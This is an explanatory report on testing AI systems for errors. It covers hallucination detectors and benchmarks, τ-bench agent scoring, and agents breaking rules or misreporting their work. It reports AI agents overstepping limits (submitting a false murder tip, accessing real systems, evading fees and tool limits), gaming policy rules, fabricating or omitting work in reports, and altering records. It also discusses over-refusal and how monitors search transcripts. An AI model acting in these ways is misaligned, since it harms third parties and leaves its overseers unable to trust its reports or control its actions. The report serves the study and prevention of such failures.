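| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. The model probably made most of the remaining errors twice, though it may also have misjudged some inconsistent pairs. More samples would catch some of these errors, but not those that a model makes every time.

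The check also reduced the number of correct answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, they used it to choose the better of the two answers rather than to decide when to abstain.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

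A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The tester collects thousands of answers with known verdicts and records the numbers that the network computed while producing each one. If h is that list of numbers, a simple probe calculates

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from the labelled answers. If w·h + b is 2 for a new answer, the probe estimates an 88% chance of error. The probe needs only one answer, so it takes much less compute to run than semantic entropy.

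*Grad Detect* (2026) instead relies on gradients, the values used to adjust a network during training. Its detector distinguished answers from abstentions with 94 to 99% accuracy on four models. Right and wrong answers overlapped much more, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained. Readers can usually recognise an abstention from the text, so the high accuracy in detecting abstentions has little practical value.

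Probes can also miss repeated errors. A probe can pick up signs that the model is uncertain, but a model that has learned a common myth may process it the same way as a fact. Training the probe on many confident errors might help if those errors leave some other trace in the model's internal activity. The tester must already know which training answers are wrong, and a probe trained on trivia may work poorly on refund rules. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the internal activity that a probe needs.

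The detectors therefore work best together. If the documents are right, checking against them can catch a myth that the model repeats with full confidence, and semantic entropy can flag a made-up claim that the documents don't cover.

### Current hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes regular figures from a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post, explains what its hallucination rate measures. Of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, it is the share to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

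hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + no answer)

OpenAI, by contrast, uses the term for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. In its SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a rate of 26% by OpenAI's definition and would have a rate of 33% (26/78) by the other. For o4-mini, the figures are 75% and 99%.

In late 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. The rate leaves out questions a model answered correctly, so these two models gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly at its maximum setting, so it was wrong on at most 21%.

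A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, because a model can achieve one by hardly ever answering. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. In an earlier 2026 list from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. The figures are also a poor guide to whether a chatbot will follow a company's documents, so an airline would have to test that separately with its own refund rules.

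The rates have fallen quickly. Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 with a net score from −100 to 100, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By spring 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. The most accurate model then, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the blog post. If both figures describe the same setting, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%.

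The net score is equivalent to a threshold of t = 0.5, so it rewards a guess only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues had argued that a separate hallucination test would change little as long as the main rankings rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main ranking (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, so reducing them can now improve a model's overall score.

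## Customer-service agents that break written rules

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer the wrong refund rule. An AI *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with tools. An agent connected to a company's booking system can change flights and pay refunds, so it may break a rule through its actions even if it states every rule correctly.

The best-known test of whether customer-service agents follow written rules is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released in June 2024. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer. Whether the agent passes depends mainly on the state of the database when the conversation ends.

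### One booking from request to verdict

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) presented *τ²-Bench*, a revised version of τ-bench. Its airline section has 50 tasks and an invented airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

In one task, the simulated customer is Sophia Silva, who wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May. She wants the same flight she booked for 10 May but does not know its number. She would like to bring Kevin Smith, but if the total is over $500 she will book only for herself. She will pay only with a single travel certificate and wants no bags or insurance. The model playing Silva has instructions to give these details as the agent asks for them.

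The agent has to get Silva's user ID, find the earlier flight in her reservations and look up the price for 26 May. If a seat costs $270, two would cost $540, so Silva would drop Smith from the booking. The policy also requires the agent to ask about insurance, list the booking details and get an explicit "yes" before booking.

The test grades the agent by comparing its final database with one produced by a reference solution. This solution is a series of tool calls, prepared in advance and run on a fresh copy of the database. Here the correct result is one new reservation for Silva on the right flight, paid for with the certificate. If the agent booked both seats or added a bag, the databases differ and the agent fails. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to include certain information, such as a price.

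This test oracle is easy to run and lets the agent word its messages as it likes. But if the agent booked the seat without waiting for Silva's "yes", it would break the policy and still pass, because the database would look the same. It would also pass if it falsely told her that the airline refunds the unused part of a certificate. τ²-bench has other kinds of check, such as whether the agent made a particular tool call, but each task uses only some of them.

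### Customers with tools of their own

τ²-bench added a telecom section in which the customer can act too. In one task, a customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't fix either problem, so it has to talk the customer through the repair, and it passes if the simulated phone is connected at the end.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail attempts and 56% of airline attempts, but only 34% of telecom attempts. When the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent direct control of the phone, its success rate rose by 18 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding the customer, which a test of the agent's reasoning alone would miss.

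The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read 100 airline conversations, and the customer made errors in 47. In 13, the error was serious enough to make the task impossible, for example when the customer asked for something that contradicted the instructions. A perfect agent would therefore have scored at most 87% on those 100 conversations. Telecom customers made serious errors in only 3 of 50 conversations, probably because the state of the phone limited what they could do and report.

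### Succeeding every time

A company also needs to know whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time. τ-bench measures this with *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Another agent might always succeed on eight tasks out of ten and always fail on the other two, so its average and its pass^8 are both 80%. The company could send those two kinds of request to human staff, but it couldn't do that with the first agent, which could fail on any task.

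In practice, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Pass^4 is zero because one of the four runs failed. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

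Barres and colleagues ran every task four times. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same average success rate in telecom (49%) as in the airline section, but its pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts at a task, fell faster in telecom as k rose, which means its telecom failures were less predictable.

Pass^k does not measure how many customers get bad service. In the example, both agents fail in one conversation out of five. Pass^k also differs from consistency, since an agent that always fails is consistent. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for a shortened version of the airline test, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while an agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50.

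### Scores in 2025 and 2026

New models soon did much better in telecom. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.2% in telecom and 88.9% in retail, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety. Changes to the test may explain part of the improvement, because Anthropic used a different model to play the customer and added instructions to prevent known mistakes.

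Airline scores have stayed lower. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% on a regularly updated list from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter says it uses *τ²-Bench* to compare the providers that run the models, rather than the models' abilities.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement introduced a harder successor in 2026, with a new banking section that spreads the rules across 698 documents. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in about 25% of the tasks. Even with exactly the documents they needed, agents reached only 40%, so finding the right rule was only part of the problem. Stronger models have come out since.

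### Answer keys that break the policy

Some airline scores were low because of errors in the test. Princeton HAL, a university project that ranks AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline section. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking the policy.

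Princeton HAL now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results, so each task is worth nearly four percentage points. The best agent listed there scores 83.1%. Removing bad tasks doesn't prevent other problems, such as an agent's instructions containing examples from the test. The project withdrew one agent's results for that reason in December 2025, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

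### The disputed flight change

The most interesting dispute was about a task in which the agent may have followed the policy too cleverly. The τ²-bench airline policy includes these rules:

- Customers cannot change basic economy flights.
- Customers can change the flights in other reservations, as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same.
- Customers can change the cabin class of any reservation, including basic economy, if they have not yet flown any part of it.

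Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes a benchmark test in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket asked to fly two days later. The correct response under the benchmark was to refuse, but the model's solution was to upgrade the ticket to ordinary economy first and then change the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that in other contexts, finding a way around an intended restriction could count as *reward hacking*, which means gaming the rules or the objective.

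The system card uses more reserved language, describing a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. It also reports a second method, in which the model cancelled the reservation and made a new one, and says that the model sometimes moved the customer back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flight.

The final downgrade to basic economy makes the ban on changing basic economy flights ineffective. Suppose basic economy costs $200 and economy $260 on both dates. The customer pays $60 for the upgrade and changes the flight. If the agent then returns the ticket to basic economy, the policy requires it to refund the $60, so the customer has changed a basic economy flight at no extra cost. Without the downgrade, the customer has paid the economy price for an economy ticket, which can be changed, and a real airline might well be happy with that sale.

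An agent may cancel and rebook a flight if the policy allows the cancellation, for example within 24 hours of booking. In an illustration of the original τ-bench, a customer wants the agent to cancel and rebook if it can't change her flight. The rules allowed the cancellation because she had booked her basic economy ticket 21 hours earlier.

The test therefore should not have counted the upgrade as a broken rule, because the expected refusal depended on an unwritten restriction. The policy was also at fault, since it banned one method of changing the flight when its purpose was apparently to prevent the change by any method. The agent deserves criticism for switching to the more expensive cabin and back, which used the rules to defeat their obvious purpose. However, it had little written guidance for doubtful cases. Under the policy, it was to transfer a customer to a human only if it could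 not handle the request itself.

Anthropic found that the model stopped using these routes when the policy explicitly stated that its purpose was to prevent modifications by any route. The company also wrote a corrected version of the airline section that fixed other errors in the tasks and grading. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
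| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but ten points ahead on the corrected ones, where Opus 4.1 also caught up with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it wrote the corrections and its newest model gained the most from them. But others found errors too. Sierra later revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks for τ³-bench, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from users, including Anthropic. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

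### Testing the test oracle

Even when an answer key is right, the program that applies it can be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined the oracle of the original τ-bench with eight checks. The first five concern the database state and the record of the agent's actions, and the other three rely on cases with known answers.

- Scoring a conversation does not change the database.
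- Scoring it twice gives the same verdict and leaves everything in the same state.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which the oracle scores conversations.
- If the oracle crashes while scoring, it restores the database and reports the crash.
- After the conversation, the database and the record still show only what the agent did.
- An agent that does nothing, or says the right words without doing the work, fails.
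- The reference solution passes.
- A correct answer passes even if it uses another accepted spelling.

To test these checks, Chen deliberately broke the oracle in 21 ways and tried each version on the retail tasks, the airline tasks and an invented set. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved measurably differently from the unaltered oracle. The checks detected 54 of these and reported no fault in the unaltered oracle. All three misses involved an oracle that hid its own crashes. The checks also missed a flaw in the real oracle, which is too lenient about numbers. It looks for the required number anywhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that should say "150" can pass by saying "1500".

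The most important fault was in how the oracle computes the correct final state. It resets the database, runs the reference solution in it and never restores the state the agent left. This doesn't affect the first verdict, because the oracle has already recorded the agent's result. But Chen's own software scored each conversation again after it ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the oracle was comparing the reference with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

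Chen scored 4,320 recorded retail conversations this way. Replaying the agents' tool calls on a clean database reduced the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay changed 1,244 conversations from a pass to a failure and none from a failure to a pass.

| Agent | Faulty score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
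| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek's agent fell from first place to third, clearly behind both Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max. Its original lead was too small to be meaningful. The replay is convincing because all 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones exactly.

These wrong scores came from Chen's second reading, so they don't imply that published τ-bench results are 29 points too high. But the same fault can lead people who study agents' behaviour from archived records to credit the agents with work they never did. Chen cites a user's report that 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in Princeton's public archive had the reference actions added at the end, as if the agent had performed them. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared although the agent had used no tools.

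τ²-bench avoids this fault by replaying the agent's actions and the reference solution in separate, fresh copies of the database. Replaying has its own weakness, because a tool whose result depends on the time may return something different the second time. The newest version isn't free of doubtful verdicts either. Chen describes an audit by Gao and Zhou of 300 retail conversations from τ³-bench, in which 24 verdicts disagreed with the recorded actions.

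### Forbidden answers and needless refusals

Many written rules concern what a model says, so testers cannot check compliance by inspecting a database. A *content policy* lists what a model must not produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. Testers collect requests that the policy forbids the model to fulfil, and a person or a model judge compares each reply with the relevant rule. The judge has to read the whole reply, because a model may begin with a refusal and then produce the forbidden content anyway. The violation rate is the share of these requests that the model fulfilled.

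A model could reduce its violation rate to zero by refusing everything. Testers therefore also collect harmless requests, especially ones that resemble forbidden requests, and measure how often the model refuses them (the *over-refusal* rate). For example, a parent may urgently need to know how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a toddler, but the question contains the same words as a request for help with poisoning someone. Refusing the parent is a failure because the policy allows the answer and the parent loses help the model is supposed to provide.

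An agent can break the airline policy or apply it too strictly. The policy lets a customer cancel a basic economy ticket booked 20 hours ago, but not one booked 30 hours ago if the customer has no insurance and has simply changed plans. Cancelling the second ticket breaks the policy, and refusing to cancel the first is needlessly strict. The final state of the database reveals both mistakes. But if most of the test's customers ask for things the policy forbids, an agent that refuses everyone will score well. An agent told to block every path to a flight change may also be too strict and refuse a basic economy customer who only wants a better seat.

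In Princeton HAL's results on the 26 airline tasks, agents' scores for complying with rules of this kind range from 0.67 to 0.99, where 1 is best. The agent with the highest accuracy scored 0.98 for compliance, and the one with the lowest accuracy scored 0.69. Agents that completed more tasks generally broke fewer rules too, but these scores cover an airline's rules and are weak evidence of how agents handle dangerous content.

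Violation and over-refusal rates are hard to weigh against each other because harmless requests are much more common than forbidden ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. With a violation rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 1%, it gives 20 forbidden answers and refuses 9,990 harmless requests. If its developer makes it more cautious and the two rates swap, it gives 10 forbidden answers and refuses 19,980 harmless requests. The change prevents 10 forbidden answers but adds 9,990 refusals of harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the forbidden answers would have helped someone make a weapon, but not if they were rude jokes.

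## Agents that act without permission or misreport their work

The airline agents in τ-bench can change nothing except an invented airline's database, so their mistakes harm no passengers. An agent with access to the live web can affect people who have nothing to do with its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites in ways that nobody had intended. They fall into four groups:

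- running commands on someone else's server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- evading limits on the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the cases.

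### A false tip about a murder

In the best-known case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for submitting tips. In its tip, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

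It is debatable whether the model broke its instructions. They prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A false tip could count as destructive, since it might waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. The instructions were also inadequate, because they did not cover the danger of sending made-up information to someone who might believe it.

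Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to the police, the company told them on 7 October, though Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. The police saw no sign of a breach of their systems, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knew something about a murder. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

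Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for the tip, since no detective acted on it. But the spam marking, which Anthropic did not control, prevented any harm. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, the company could not have warned the police for more than two months.

The company attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that when an obstacle blocks a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. The false tip was different, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. A detective reading the tip could not have known this explanation, though it may help engineers find the cause.

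Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also begun moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems and is changing how it trains its models. In addition, it has built a tool that blocked every case in the report in the company's own tests. Anthropic built the tool in response to those cases, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new ones or how often it would block legitimate work. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

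### When the task is finished and something else is wrong

A check on the final result would probably have passed the run that produced the false tip, because the model had to perform an example task on a web page, and it filled in and submitted a form. The harm was a false entry in the police's records. This is a *side effect*, a change to something other than what the task was about.

In other cases, the fault is in how the agent reached the result. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The query might not have changed the database. The analysis could also have been correct, in which case someone who checked only the statistics would have found nothing wrong.

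The airline benchmarks avoid much of this problem because comparing the whole database exposes a wrongly cancelled flight even if nobody thought to look for it. Testers can't compare the whole web this way, so they have to choose in advance which parts to check, and few would have thought to include a police tip form.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had the same weakness. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A score based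 only on whether the model found the flag could not distinguish those nine runs from the others.

### Checking the record of actions

Most agent software keeps a log, or transcript, of each tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back. A test oracle can check each entry against rules about what the agent may do, without needing the correct result of the task. For example, a rule might allow an agent to submit forms only on a list of test websites. An oracle with this rule would have flagged the false tip on the day the model sent it.

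The same kind of check can run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for cases where a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. If the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. But this description would not cover the Philadelphia case, because the model was supposed to be on the web and was not trying to escape.

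The record may also leave out a fact that determines whether an action was acceptable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. A command that the test required against a simulated server was an intrusion when sent to a real one, so a checker has to know which kind of server received it.

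The number of records also makes incidents hard to find. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company noticed the gap only in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

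Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search with an 80% chance of detecting each such incident, independently of the others, would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the review wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to read. The search was for serious incidents, so many milder ones, such as a false tip, may also have occurred.

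An agent may also interfere with the evidence. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic presents case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore record what the agent does somewhere the agent can't change it, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account.

### Reports of work that never happened

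People often rely on that account because a log can run to thousands of lines and the agent ends with a neat summary. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) shows how this goes wrong. It examines failures that depend on both the language model and its *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls, reads its output and selects what information to give it next.

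The researchers collected every problem report up to April 2026 from four open-source projects. Codex and Gemini-CLI are agents that people use directly, mostly for programming, while LangChain and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents. Of the 32,373 reports, 3,037 described a bug that could involve a call to the model and had attracted enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these and identified 255 in which the failure depended on a particular response from the model. They sorted these 255 by what the user saw.

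| What the user saw | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible but wrong result, with no warning (*silent error*) | 108 | 42% |
| A crash, or a session that could not continue | 71 | 28% |
| An error message in place of a normal reply | 34 | 13% |
| The agent repeating the same action without progress | 33 | 13% |
| No visible progress | 9 | 4% |

In one silent error, the harness shortened a long conversation to save space after Codex had edited several files. The shortened version left out the edits, so Codex made a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. The user got no warning that Codex had lost track of its work.

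Twenty of the 255 reports involved fabricated statements, in which the model's claims did not match the facts on the user's computer. In one, Codex claimed to have started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the data that the application sent. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls. In another, a CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results without running the search tool. Eighteen of the 20 were silent errors. A fluent progress report does not trigger an error in the harness, so the user has to compare the report with the tool log to notice the problem.

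The harness often determines whether a failure is silent. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 reports), while Gemini-CLI most often let the model try again, which led to endless retries in 13 of 29 reports. Silent errors made up 68% of the reports for Codex but only 11% for LangChain. LangChain's lower share doesn't show that its agents were more trustworthy, since 79% of its reports were crashes. A team that makes its harness more tolerant could therefore have fewer crashes but more wrong results that nobody notices.

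The study can't show how common silent errors are in everyday use because it includes only failures that someone noticed, reported and discussed with others. Users notice nearly every crash, but they may never discover that an agent skipped a test it claimed to have run, so the true share of silent errors among these failures is probably higher than 42%.

Users and developers also disagreed about whether the harness or the model was at fault. In 168 of the 255 reports, users blamed the harness or suggested changing it. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, and took no clear position or did not respond in the remaining 154. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before the agent edited it. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried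 this and that the problem had to be solved in the model. Better training may well be the lasting solution, but in the meantime a harness could compare the agent's claims with its own log and warn users when they differ.

### Reports that leave things out

An agent's report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

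Suppose someone asks an agent to total a company's sales from twelve monthly files, and the file for June is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and replies, "I added up the sales files and the total is $1.1 million." The statement is accurate, but the reader will assume the figure covers the full year.

Checking each claim against the log would expose an invented test but not the missing month. To find omissions, a checker has to start with the log and look in the report for each event that affected the result. This is harder to automate. Agents often run into small errors and recover from them, and a report that listed every one would be too long to be useful. Someone has to decide which errors matter to the reader, and the log alone isn't enough to determine that.

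Automated testers, like trusting users, can wrongly accept an agent's claim that it succeeded. SpecOps, a tester for AI agents from March 2026, uses separate language models to write a test, set it up, run it and judge the result. Dividing the work this way doesn't prevent the mistake unless the judging model checks evidence other than the agent's report. For example, if an agent reports sending an email that is still a draft, a judge that reads only the report will pass it, while one that opens the outbox can discover that the email wasn't sent.

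### What European law counts as a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines one class of failure by its consequences. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
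- serious harm to property or the environment

Two reporting duties rely on this definition. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The other duty covers providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. It was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

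The false tip would almost certainly not qualify. It injured nobody and damaged nothing, and it happened in the United States, where the EU's rules on fundamental rights would not normally apply. The same action by the model could qualify in an EU country if it led the police to arrest an innocent person, because the definition includes indirect consequences.

The agent bugs that Chen and colleagues describe would rarely qualify either. An overwritten file or an invented test is a nuisance for a programmer, though it could become a serious incident if the untested code later controlled a power station or a medical device. The unauthorised access in the security tests is harder to classify. Anthropic describes real effects on people and organisations in the AISI runs, but whether they amount to serious harm to property depends on what the models did. The EU's voluntary code of practice for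 general-purpose models (2025) comes closer to covering such events because it sets reporting deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The Act's deadlines would not have dealt with the police's main complaint. Providers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine or ten days after discovering it, which would have met that deadline. Most of the delay came in the 72 days before that, when the company did not know what its model had done.

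## Two drops in Claude's quality that tests missed, 2025 and 2026

A drop in the quality of a model's answers is harder to detect than a false police tip, which is a single event with a record that someone can find by searching long enough. Every version of a language model makes mistakes, so a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether last week's version would have given a better one. Detecting a drop requires comparing the failure rates before and after it.

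Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two drops in Claude's quality. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Both times, users complained for weeks before the company found the causes, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems they described.

### Three faults on the servers

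In 2025 the faults were in the systems that run the models. On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. These servers produced worse answers to ordinary requests. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers misdirected many more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

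The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a message, the follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong servers. If routing were random, hardly anyone would have more than a few requests misrouted. If it were completely sticky, eight people would have all 100 misrouted and the other 992 would have none. This helps explain why users' reports contradicted each other. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

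On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The setting occasionally caused Claude to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. A simple rule can serve as the test oracle for this failure because a Thai word in an English answer is easy to detect, but the rule must allow for users who asked for a translation.

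### How the likeliest word disappeared

The remaining fault involved the compiler for the TPUs. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows. To avoid nonsense, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. It then draws one of these at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often.

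Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model gives "Paris" a probability of 96%, "the" 2% and "located" 1%, and thousands of other tokens share the last 1%. With a threshold of 99%, the software keeps the first three and picks "Paris" about 97 times in 100. If "Paris" is missing from the list, the software has to pick another token, even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

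Sorting the list takes time because Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips or more, so the company used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens quickly. This shortcut can make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the randomness setting was zero, a setting that should make the model choose that token every time. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them run faster. In decimal terms, one step might record the top probability as 0.46 and another as 0.457. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely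 one.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released a fix for the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in the shortcut itself. For certain model set-ups and certain numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this fault had been dormant until removing the workaround activated it.

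The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It also undid the change for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, because users' reports were consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault on that model. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which it found no longer slowed the models much.

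### Three changes to Claude Code

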